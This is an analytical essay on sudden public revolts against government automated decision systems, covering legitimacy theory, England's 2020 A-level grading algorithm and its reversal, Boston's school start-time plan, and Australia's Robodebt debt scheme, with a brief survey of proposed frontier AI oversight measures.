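# What sudden public revolts against automated decision systems predict for AI governance

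## Automated decisions, legitimacy and what counts as a revolt

Governments use software to make or guide many decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit, which tax returns to inspect, and whether to grant a visa. Most of these decisions attract little notice. Occasionally, many people suddenly and publicly refuse to accept them, and ministers have to respond. In 2020, British ministers dropped computed exam grades within days, while Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for money, ran for years before the government stopped it. What follows such revolts, and does any of it apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day?

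A fair amount of evidence exists on past revolts, but it applies to frontier AI only by analogy. How good the analogy looks depends a lot on what one counts as a decision, a revolt or a response.

### What an automated decision system is

An automated decision system is software, anything from a simple rule to a trained model, that makes or steers decisions about people. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, explain that some researchers prefer this term to "algorithm" or "AI" because it emphasizes the systems' political role in assisting or replacing human judgment rather than the technique they use. But such a broad term is hard to apply. New York City convened a task force on these systems in 2018, and its members spent the first several months failing to agree on what they were studying, including whether an Excel spreadsheet qualified.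 Under the broad definition, a spreadsheet does qualify if an official uses it to decide what somebody gets.

The simplest systems apply rules that officials wrote in advance. For example, a programmer turns a benefits agency's policy (such as income below some amount and at least one dependent child) into code, and the software applies it to every claim. The software doesn't learn, but it can still go badly wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a system for deciding which sick people should get a state-provided caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee. A caseworker with some discretion would have seen the absurdity at once, but the form had no place to record the amputation.

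A statistical system gets its rule from data. The Silicon Valley Triage Tool in Santa Clara County, California, uses records from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services the most over the next year. The aim is to save money by giving those people priority for permanent housing. No official decided how much weight each record should carry, but someone chose to predict cost, and as Levy and colleagues point out, that is an ethical choice. A young person who costs little now but may suffer for decades could be ranked low on the list.

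Automated decision systems appeal to American local governments because they promise more service for less money. These governments have limited power to raise revenue and get a shrinking share of their revenue from higher levels of government. Officials also hope for consistency, since software applies a fixed rule the same way every time. Decision-makers can also blame an algorithm for a bad result. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff, personnel there blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right", although it had followed the rules that decision-makers gave it.

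Nobody has a good count of how many automated decision systems exist. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, cite a 2024 British audit survey in which 37% of 87 government bodies said they were using AI and about 70% were piloting or planning it. In the Netherlands, the public register listed only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies had reported. Researchers can therefore collect cases of revolt without knowing what share of systems provoke them, and the well-known cases are well known because they failed so visibly.

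### Legitimacy and its three sources

A decision is legitimate, in the sense that helps explain revolts, when the people it affects believe that a rightful authority made it in an acceptable way, even if they dislike the result. Someone who fails a driving test, for example, may be furious but still accept the result.

Philosophers often use "legitimacy" in a normative sense, which concerns whether an authority's power has a proper justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with a descriptive sense, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate if its members have a certain faith in it. People sometimes put up with a system that wrongs them or reject one that treats them fairly. To predict revolts, we should look at what people believe, but a lack of protest doesn't show that a system is justified.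 The political theorist David Beetham took an intermediate position that seems about right for this subject. He held that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's own beliefs, which lets us ask what a system must do to meet that standard.

Political scientists commonly sort the demands into three types. Fritz Scharpf set out input and output legitimacy in 1999, and Schmidt (2010) added throughput legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. Input legitimacy comes from having a say, through elections, representatives or protest. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problem and, Schmidt adds, fit with what citizens value. Throughput legitimacy depends on the process in between, including whether officials answer for the decision, whether people can see how it was made, and whether outside groups get a hearing.

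Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union. *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) applies the same three headings to algorithms in government. If the benefits agency's written policy is vague, the programmer has to fill the gaps, so someone no voter chose is making policy, which is an input problem. If a claimant spots an error and has no way to report it, throughput has failed, and if the payment is wrong, output has failed. Schmidt argues that a gain or loss in any one of the three affects the other two. For example, people who have just received a wrong decision are much more likely to ask who approved the system.

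Accuracy is only part of output legitimacy, so an accurate system can still be illegitimate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine an insurer that charges more to cover a bright red sports car because cars of that type have more accidents. Even if the statistics are right, a highly skilled driver who owns one will object to paying for other people's driving records. Similarly, a welfare agency might predict which claimants will break the rules, be right nine times in ten, and suspend payments to everyone on the list without giving a reason or a hearing. A more accurate model would reduce the number of people suspended by mistake, but the others would still lose their income over something they haven't done yet.

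The driver can at least try another insurer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* argues that governments should be held to a higher standard than companies because citizens are subject to a state system's results without being its users, and often cannot opt out.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think automated decision systems should be compared with bureaucracies rather than with individual officials. Bureaucracies have usually made the decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, and because individuals are unreliable, they constrain their officials with formal rules, a duty to give reasons and a route of appeal. Software that replaces a bureaucracy has to match those protections. This seems to answer the defence that human officials are opaque and biased too, sometimes more than the software, except where the old procedure also gave no reasons and allowed no appeal.

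Some evidence suggests that real public arguments run along these lines. In *Algorithm of Interest*, a master's thesis, Agirbas (2024) analysed petitions and media texts from one Australian, one British and one Dutch scandal and found that they centred on whether the procedure was fair and whether the outcomes were fairly distributed. Three scandals make a small sample, and Agirbas began from a theory of justice, so the analysis was likely to find justice in the texts. Still, the finding hints that people were angry about more than plain error.

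### What counts as a revolt

A public revolt is open, collective rejection of a system, loud enough that those in charge must answer for it in public. The system's legitimacy collapses when no minister or agency head can still publicly defend its decisions.

Automated systems can also be challenged or ended without a public revolt. A single claimant can bring a lawsuit, and the government can defend its system in court for years. In South Africa, the government introduced a digital programme in 2020 to work out who was eligible for its Social Relief of Distress grant, and the High Court later found the automated vetting unconstitutional and invalid. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the government has appealed and the case is going to the Supreme Court of Appeal. The case is not entirely separate from public revolt,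 because one of the two organisations that sued, #PayTheGrants, is a civil society movement. But the threat to the system comes from a court ruling, which a higher court could overturn regardless of public opinion.

An official review starts inside government and may involve no public anger. The New York task force was one such review, and its discussion stayed abstract because the city was reluctant to hand over data on its own systems. In a quiet cancellation, an agency drops a tool because it costs too much or works poorly, and most of the people it sorted never hear about it. Counting all of these as "public backlash" overstates what anger can do.

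A sympathetic news story isn't enough to make a revolt either. In 2011, Washington, D.C. dismissed more than 200 teachers for supposedly poor performance under a scoring system called IMPACT. Agirbas retells the case of Sarah Wysocki, who lost her job because her pupils' maths and reading scores had not risen as much as the system predicted, even though her assistant principal had warmly praised her teaching that May. Her case, which *The Washington Post* covered, is on its own a well-publicised grievance. It becomes part of a revolt if many people reject the scores together and the city has to defend them.

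### Levels of response, and three clocks

"The government backed down" can mean several things, and it is worth keeping four levels apart:

- Officials withdraw the decisions already made, so that a cut benefit goes back to its old amount.
- They stop the system, so that it makes no new decisions.
- They compensate people for what the decisions cost them.
- They change the general rules, which bind other agencies and the next system as well.

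Governments can respond by undoing decisions, withdrawing the system, compensating people or changing the general rules, and none of the four guarantees any other. A reversal is either of the first two, or both. An agency can restore this year's payments and run the same software next year, or switch the software off and leave thousands of old decisions in place. Compensation tends to be slower because somebody has to reopen individual cases and set an amount for each. A change in the general rules requires the least from a government when a minister announces it, but it is the hardest to judge at the time because its value depends on whether anyone still applies it years later.

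Speed also needs careful measurement, because the result depends on the starting date. Suppose an agency's software first wrongly cuts a family's payment on 1 March 2021. A newspaper exposes the error on 1 December 2022, crowds gather outside the ministry on 10 January 2023, and the minister withdraws the decisions on 20 January. The reversal took nearly 23 months from the first harm, 50 days from public discovery and ten days from mass protest. All three figures are correct, but a minister will prefer the shortest, while the family has good reason to prefer the longest.

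The gaps between the clocks depend partly on how decisions reach people. Exam results go out to everyone on the same morning, so harm, discovery and protest can all begin within hours. Welfare debts arrive by letter, one household at a time, and each household may assume the mistake is its own. A comparison that uses only the protest clock will miss most of that difference. The clocks are also hard to apply, because the date of first harm is often a guess, victims discover the problem long before the public does, and the protest clock has no starting point if there was never a mass protest.

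### Frontier AI and what overseeing it would mean

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of a draft federal bill, describes frontier AI as the most advanced, powerful, general-purpose models available. Because those models keep changing, lawmakers tend to define the category by computing power and company size. One draft, described in the forum post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, would cover, roughly, labs that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year.

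A frontier model becomes part of an automated decision system only when it is used to help make decisions, such as when a welfare office uses it to assess claims. The American state bills on frontier AI mostly concern other dangers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, finds that all the bills it compares cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. These dangers may involve no individual decision that could be withdrawn, so that level of response has no obvious counterpart for frontier models. The other two levels do have counterparts, since a model can be halted and the general rules can be changed.

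Current proposals for oversight use one or more of four measures. The first is testing a model for dangerous capabilities, preferably before release. The second is licensing, which requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. The third is incident reporting, which requires developers to tell an authority about serious failures by a deadline, set at 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act. The fourth, a power to halt, has had the least success in the states. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had kept that requirement.

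The AI laws passed so far mostly concern disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger bills before Congress, none of which is law. Each would let the federal government block dangerous models, one through a full licensing regime. For now, the federal arrangement is voluntary. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies had signed a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls. They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

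## Exam grades and school start times withdrawn within days or weeks

In March 2020 the British government closed schools to slow the spread of Covid-19 and cancelled that summer's exams in England. The cancellation mattered most for A-levels, which pupils take at about 18, usually in three or four subjects. Universities make most of their offers before results come out, on condition of certain grades, so a single grade in August can decide where someone studies that autumn. Grades run from A* to E, and a U means ungraded.

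The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to produce grades without exams and to keep their spread similar to previous years. Teachers tend to be generous when they predict grades, so Ofqual couldn't meet the second requirement by simply using their predictions. It decided to use a statistical model.

### How Ofqual worked out a grade

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the grading method. For each pupil in each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought the pupil would most likely have got and the pupil's rank among everyone taking the subject there. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because research suggests that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their results.

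The exam boards, which set and mark the papers in a normal year, then did the following for most A-level subjects at each school:

1. They took the school's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019 and worked out what share of pupils had reached each grade or better.
2. They looked up how the earlier pupils and the 2020 class had done in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. National data showed how often pupils with given GCSE results went on to get each A-level grade, so the boards could predict what each group would get if it performed like the country as a whole.
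3. They moved the school's past results up or down by the difference between the two predictions.
4. They laid the ranking over the resulting set of grades, starting from the top.
5. They turned each pupil's position into a mark, and set national grade boundaries so that the totals for the whole country came out close to Ofqual's prediction.

The third step has a short formula. For any grade, the predicted share of the class at that grade or better is

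P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got there, p is the share that the national pattern predicts for those earlier pupils, and q is the same prediction for the 2020 class. The factor r is the proportion of pupils with GCSE results on file, in whichever of the two groups has the lower proportion. If few pupils have records, the adjustment shrinks and the school's history counts for more.

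In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's earlier pupils had got a B or better. From the national pattern, Ofqual predicted 38.3% for those pupils and 43.7% for the 2020 class, which had stronger GCSEs. It multiplied the difference by r, which was 0.89, and added the result to the school's earlier 42.7%. This gave a prediction for 2020 of 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%.

That formula does not include the teacher's predicted grade. In a large class, the predicted grade had essentially no effect beyond helping to rank the pupils.

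Ofqual treated small classes differently because three years of results are a poor guide to how a group of four will do. It measured class size with the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year and the number across the earlier years, an average that stays low if either number is low. Below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone set the grades, and in between the boards blended the two. A school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years has a size of 12 on this measure, so its teachers' grades would count for 30% and the model for 70%.

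This exception affected some subjects far more than others. About 70% of the schools offering German had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades in full, compared with 8% of those offering psychology. Because teachers' grades were generally high, pupils in small groups had an advantage. Ofqual foresaw this and considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep the national totals on target, but decided that this would be unfair to pupils in large classes.

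### Why the best pupil in a class could miss the top grade

Suppose 60 pupils at a school took A-level chemistry between 2017 and 2019. Six of them got an A and none got an A*. The 2020 class has 20 pupils. Maya's teachers rank her first and predict an A*. Her GCSE results put her in the top tenth of the country, while all her classmates and all the earlier pupils are close to the national average.

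The class is too big for the small-class exception, and the school's history contributes no A*s, so Maya can only get one through the GCSE adjustment. In Ofqual's illustrative national figures, 36% of pupils in the top tenth get an A*, compared with about 0.5% of pupils like her classmates. Replacing an average pupil with Maya therefore raises the class's expected number of A*s by about 0.36. But the boards had to match the predicted share with whole pupils, so nobody gets an A* unless the expected number reaches 0.5. Maya gets an A unless the national boundary happens to fall far enough to reach her. Working harder in her last two years would not have helped, because she is already ranked first.

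The same arithmetic determined the lowest grades. In Ofqual's worked example, the pupil ranked last of 35 gets a U because 4 of the school's 89 earlier pupils had received one.

### What Ofqual knew beforehand

Ofqual knew about pupils like Maya. Its chair, Roger Taylor, and two colleagues answered MPs' questions on 2 September 2020, in a hearing published as the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). One MP said Ofqual had estimated that high achievers at low-performing schools made up about 0.2% of young people. Taylor said that Ofqual had spent a lot of time on the problem and had looked for signs such as a school with generally modest predictions and one pupil far above the rest. Lawyers advised that correcting anomalies in advance would mean making arbitrary judgements. Ofqual left the anomalies to the appeals process,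 so these pupils would receive a wrong grade and then have to contest it.

Outsiders had warned of the same thing. *Knowledge, Expertise and Policy in the Examinations crisis in England* (Ozga, Baird and colleagues) draws on official papers and interviews with 16 people involved in exam policy. It reports early concerns about outliers and the reliance on past results. Schools Week (2021) published released emails, including one containing a warning that inequality would be "baked into the system". The Royal Statistical Society offered help, but declined to take part when Ofqual asked for a confidentiality agreement.

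Huy Duong sent Parliament an analysis of data from one Oxford school. The analysis concluded that the plan had "virtually no chance" of both being fair to individuals and controlling grade inflation. Duong later complained, in a comment below Booth's *Ex-Ofqual chair* (2021), that Ofqual never disclosed how small a group it would apply its statistics to.

Few people could check the model in advance, because Ofqual withheld the precise details. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) told schools in late July that the details would come out on results days. Ofqual feared that some schools would otherwise work out their grades early. That concern was reasonable, but the delay meant that the model's first full public test used real grades.

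### From results day to reversal

Scotland, which has its own exams and had its own model, dropped its adjusted grades on 11 August, two days before England's results were due. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had attributed the anger there to the treatment of poorer communities, and was confident that its own model didn't have that fault.

On 12 August Williamson responded by changing the appeals policy to a "triple lock", which let pupils choose between the calculated grade, the grade from a valid mock exam (a practice exam held at school) and an exam in the autumn. That same day, before anyone in England had received an A-level grade, the legal firm Foxglove announced that it had threatened legal action on behalf of a student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford. Parfitt-Ford also started a petition, which gathered more than 250,000 signatures (Pénicaud, 2022, *Responsible use of algorithms in the public sector*).

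The results came out on Thursday 13 August, and 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. On Saturday 15 August, Williamson was still insisting "No U-turn, no change", according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*.

The promise about mock exams collapsed that same day. Few pupils had sat a full set of papers under proper exam conditions, so Ofqual wanted appeals to stay consistent with the teachers' grades. Without that consistency, a head teacher who had already certified that a B was the most likely result might have to certify that an A was more likely. Ofqual published guidance to this effect at about three in the afternoon. Taylor said that Williamson's office had agreed to it, but that Williamson rang in the evening to say it was not government policy. Ofqual's board met at around ten, and Ofqual took the guidance down that night.

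Taylor told MPs that by then it looked as though 85% to 90% of candidates would get what was in effect their teachers' grade, while a small number would miss out because they could not use the mock-exam route. That would have been very hard to defend.

On Sunday hundreds of students demonstrated, chanting against the algorithm. That evening Ofqual decided to give up the calculated grades, and the government announced the change on Monday 17 August, for GCSEs as well as A-levels. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

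The harm and its public discovery both began on results morning, so the reversal took four days counted from either. GCSE results had not yet gone out, so the government could withdraw one set of decisions and stop the system before it issued another.

The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, and the most senior official in the education department, Jonathan Slater, left their posts in August, and Taylor stood down in December. Williamson, the minister who had set the policy these officials carried out, stayed in office longer than all three. A former adviser told Schools Week that Williamson had offered to resign but Johnson refused.

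### A bad model, a bad policy or bad communication

John Craven, the head of a social mobility charity, blames the design of the model in *How might Ofqual have avoided this turmoil?* He argues that it capped the grades of outstanding pupils at weak schools, held back improving schools, and favoured small classes. Private schools tend to have small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7%, compared with 0.3% at sixth-form colleges, which teach pupils aged 16 to 18. At one small private school, the share rose from 18% to 48%.

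Craven thinks a better design could have avoided much of this. For example, the boards could have checked whether the grades a school predicted to universities had risen since the previous year, which would have picked up an unusually strong class. Schools could also have been allowed to appeal before results day.

Ofqual replied that it had found no evidence of systematic bias. But the education department's figures showed that, at grade C and above, the gap between teachers' grades and calculated grades was 10.42% for poorer pupils and 8.34% for better-off ones. Ofqual's research director, Michelle Meadows, told MPs that the final grade is what affects a pupil's life, and that each group's final grades had changed about as much as they do in any year. Taylor added that standardisation had given private schools less of an advantage than teachers' grades alone would have.

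Most of this is compatible with Craven's criticism. Private schools could gain on 2019 and still gain less than they would have from unadjusted teachers' grades. The disagreement is over pupils who receive free school meals, a common marker of poverty, because Craven says the gap between them and everyone else widened at the top grades. Ofqual's finding was also fairly limited. It showed that the model treated large groups about as exams had, and exam results in England already differed a lot between rich and poor. Because the finding was about groups, it does not show whether Maya got the right grade.

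When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, leaving out very small groups, the model placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual compared this to the normal level of disagreement between examiners. But the test assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly, and a pupil can lose a university place if their result is one grade too low.

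Taylor came to think the policy was the problem. He told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept it. In his example, 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, 200 have a bad day and get a B. A model that keeps grades at their usual level also has to give 200 pupils a B, but none of the 1,000 has had a bad day, and all of them can reasonably think they are A-grade pupils.

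This looks like the central problem, and better statistics would not avoid it. Craven's changes might well have helped Maya, but Ofqual would still have had to choose the 200.

Taylor had an obvious interest in blaming the policy, since he chaired Ofqual, which built the model. But a government official told Ozga and colleagues much the same in an interview, saying that if avoiding grade inflation is the main aim, "you end up with an algorithm". Taylor also admitted in 2021, Booth reports, that Ofqual had known many people would get the wrong grade and feel a deep sense of injustice.

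It is less clear that a better policy was available. Ofqual had first advised holding socially distanced exams or delaying exams, and also raised the idea of a leaving certificate that didn't try to imitate exam grades. Ministers thought the public would accept neither distanced exams nor certificates, and Taylor concedes they were probably right. Kernohan (2021), in *Legitimacy and Ofqual*, criticises another of Taylor's alternatives, in which universities would have cancelled all their offers and made new ones using teachers' grades. Every applicant in the country would have lost their place at the last minute, and Kernohan doubts people would have found this any more acceptable.

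Kernohan does take seriously Taylor's distinction between accuracy and legitimacy. People can reasonably prefer a system they accept to a more accurate one they don't. A pupil who does badly in an exam has at least sat the paper. Taylor told MPs that pupils in 2020 had not "been able to take some action", and that an appeal had little to go on because there was no independent work to look at. In Schmidt's terms, this was a throughput failure, which more accurate predictions would not have fixed.

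The official statistics watchdog put more weight on how the regulators tried to win public confidence. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) covers all four nations of the United Kingdom, which each used a different model and all went back to schools' grades. The watchdog faults the regulators for saying too little about the models' limits and for checking few individual results before release. Where they tested public acceptability, they mostly asked about the process rather than its effect on individual pupils. The watchdog accepts that gaps between groups did not widen, but thinks the belief that poorer pupils had lost out was a key cause of the anger.

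Better communication might have helped, though perhaps not by preventing the revolt. Meadows later told Schools Week that people hadn't understood the true impact of what Ofqual was consulting them on, and would have been less positive if they had. If that is right, more openness in May would probably have started the revolt earlier, while there was still time to change the plan. The watchdog itself says that any model would have had difficulty.

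The policy explanation seems the strongest. Four different models failed, which counts against the idea that one regulator's technical choices were decisive. But the failures were not independent, because all four models relied on schools' past results and Scotland's reversal made England's harder to avoid.

### What the reversal cost

In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades were A or A*. The model would have raised that share by about 2.4 percentage points, and after the reversal it reached 38.1%, according to Craven's figures. Because pupils kept the higher of the model's grade and their teachers' prediction, the final results were even higher than the teachers had predicted.

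Tens of thousands more students met the conditions of their first-choice offer, and selective universities had to find room for them. Other universities faced losing students and income. Some universities had already used their spare places to admit disadvantaged applicants who had missed a grade, and Craven says the reversal undid this. Pupils whose schools had predicted grades cautiously lost ground to others. Better-off pupils also gained more from teachers' grades than poorer ones did. One MP told the September hearing that he was now getting far more complaints about the reversal than about the original results.

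The effects lasted several years. The government cancelled exams again in 2021 and relied on teachers from the start, with only light checks, and the share of A and A* grades rose to 44.3%. Ofqual then brought grades down gradually over two years. Britain later adopted transparency rules for government algorithms, but ministers had immediately concluded that they should avoid algorithms altogether in exams. The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that other public bodies would avoid them too, even where a model would be useful.

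### Boston's school start times

Boston had gone through a smaller version of this in December 2017. The city's public schools save money by using the same bus for several schools each morning, which only works if the schools start at different times. Three operations researchers at MIT, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, wrote software that could plan bus routes and start times together. Officials wanted later starts for teenagers, who need the sleep, and earlier finishes for young children. They also wanted to hold down transport costs and share convenient times more fairly. The software searched for timetables that did well on all these goals.

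The city's School Committee approved the reform unanimously, and the district then published the new times for the following autumn. Most schools would have had to change. The plan would have mainly helped teenagers and mostly hurt families with younger children, many of whom learned that their elementary school would start at about 7:15 a.m. and finish in the early afternoon. Parents with fixed working hours would have had to find, and often pay for, several more hours of childcare. They protested at once, and on 22 December, about two weeks after families first saw the plan, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped it.

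In *The Boston Globe* that month, Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito of MIT defended the design, arguing that the software had done what officials asked. Officials could have given it different priorities, such as a limit on how far any school's start time could move, and it would have produced a different timetable. Defenders also argued that the old times favoured white pupils and that the new ones would have been more equal.

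Both points may be right, but they don't address the objection of a parent who has to be at work at nine and had no say in the priorities. Boston did use the team's bus-routing method, which the designers credit with removing 50 buses and saving $5 million a year. The new routes caused much less trouble because changing a bus route rarely disrupts a family's whole day.

### What the two cases share, and what they cannot prove

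Families across a whole city or, in England's case, a whole country found out on the same day and could immediately compare notes. They could also see that they had lost something, without a statistician's help, by checking the grade that arrived against the teacher's prediction, or the new start time against the old one. It is usually much harder to work out that a welfare payment is wrong.

Many of the people who lost out knew how to complain. Families with children bound for university lobbied their MPs, and one student had lawyers ready before the results were out. They could also direct the pressure at officials with the power to reverse the decisions. In Boston, Chang could withdraw the timetable himself. In England, the division of responsibility between Williamson and Ofqual was unclear, as the telephone calls of 15 August showed, but the public held Williamson responsible as education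 secretary, and he and Ofqual together could end the policy over a weekend.

Having a ready fallback probably mattered as much as the anger. Exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June, and Boston could keep its old timetable by doing nothing. In both cases the problems caused by going back came later and affected other people, such as universities with full lecture halls in October, the next year's applicants, and Boston teenagers who still had to get up too early. That made the decision easy for a minister facing angry families.

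We can't tell from two cases which of these features caused the fast reversals, because both cases had all of them. We also chose these cases because they ended quickly. To know whether same-day harm and a ready fallback usually lead to a fast reversal, we would need to know how many systems had both and survived.

Even the role of protest is uncertain. According to Taylor, Ofqual's board already thought on Saturday night, before Sunday's demonstration, that teachers' grades were probably the only solution, partly because the mock-exam policy could not work. Public anger still mattered because it had led to that policy, but a government with a workable appeals system might have taken longer to withdraw the grades.

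## Welfare debt and fraud systems stopped only after years

Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used automated systems to look for overpaid or fraudulent benefits. Stopping them took from just under two years to more than six, and some of the people the systems harmed were still waiting for compensation in late 2026.

### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australian welfare payments fall as a person's fortnightly earnings rise, so recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, the welfare agency. The tax office's records are less detailed, because employers report total pay for periods of up to a year. Officials had compared the two sets of records for years to look for undeclared income, and they picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

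Robodebt began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016, and removed most of this work. The overview from a later royal commission, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the new procedure. Software compared the records and sent letters telling people to explain any difference on a website. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's real income. Many people who did reply confirmed the total, which was often correct for the year as a whole, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it.

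Suppose a student claims benefits from July to December, finishes the course, and then works from January to June for A$2,000 a fortnight. The Australian tax year starts in July, so both periods fall in the same year. The student earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work, which averages A$1,000 across the year's 26 fortnights. The student truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 every fortnight.

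The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce the payment by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although the student owes nothing.

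Averaging works only if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford noticed the problem in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, thought "they can't possibly have done that". By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

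Robodebt made recipients disprove the debt, which was a bigger change than its use of averaging. The scheme had no statistical model, and officials had sometimes used averaging before, often with the recipient's agreement. Recipients now needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. In 2016, Parliament had also removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring it.

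Many people never saw the letter because the department sent it to an old address. Officials deliberately left out the telephone number of the team responsible to push people towards the website. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that most debts would be calculated by averaging.

### Three years between the outcry and the reversal

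In late 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers warned that averaging people's income might conflict with the law, which is based on what they actually earn each fortnight. Ministers learned in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the version intended for cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and left out any mention of averaging. The budget that May included A$1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from a package in which the scheme was the main measure.

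In September 2016 the department went from a trial on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By December the press and social media were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts. Reporters described families who had received a demand at Christmas, and a young man who had died by suicide. The independent MP Andrew Wilkie had already warned ministers and the ombudsman after hearing from frightened constituents, as he recalls in *Royal commission blows lid on robodebt* (Wilkie, 2023). Volunteers collected people's stories on a website called #NotMyDebt.

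The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Instead, ministers attacked complainants in the media and maintained that the calculation had not changed. The ombudsman opened an investigation and received a legal opinion that defended averaging as a last resort but cited no law. The ombudsman's April 2017 report said the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available. Ministers then cited that report in their answers to journalists, a Senate committee and others.

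Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt on its own. The department corrected those people's debts but kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had it finalised.

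According to Clarke's case study, the agency kept affected people's cases out of court for more than two years. Victoria Legal Aid got Madeleine Masterton's case into the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. Its lawyers also persuaded it to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

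On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Eight days later it consented to judgment against it in a second case, which Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato. Ministers gave up the old debts only six months later, after advice that the government would lose a class action. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) put the unlawful demands against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

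### What Australia has paid so far

The government refunded that money and in November 2020 agreed to pay a further A$112 million, mainly for lost interest. After legal costs, this came to about A$260 for each eligible person. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the deal in June 2021. Murphy called the affair "shameful" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and said that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

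The royal commission then heard 115 witnesses, received more than 958,000 government documents, and in 2023 reported "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. This finding made Murphy's preference for the stuff-up explanation look too generous. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the new evidence led a group of claimants to conclude that the old settlement was unfair and to try to have it set aside.

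The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$548.5 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of that as compensation, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The average is A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says claimants who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about thirteen years after the first pilots.

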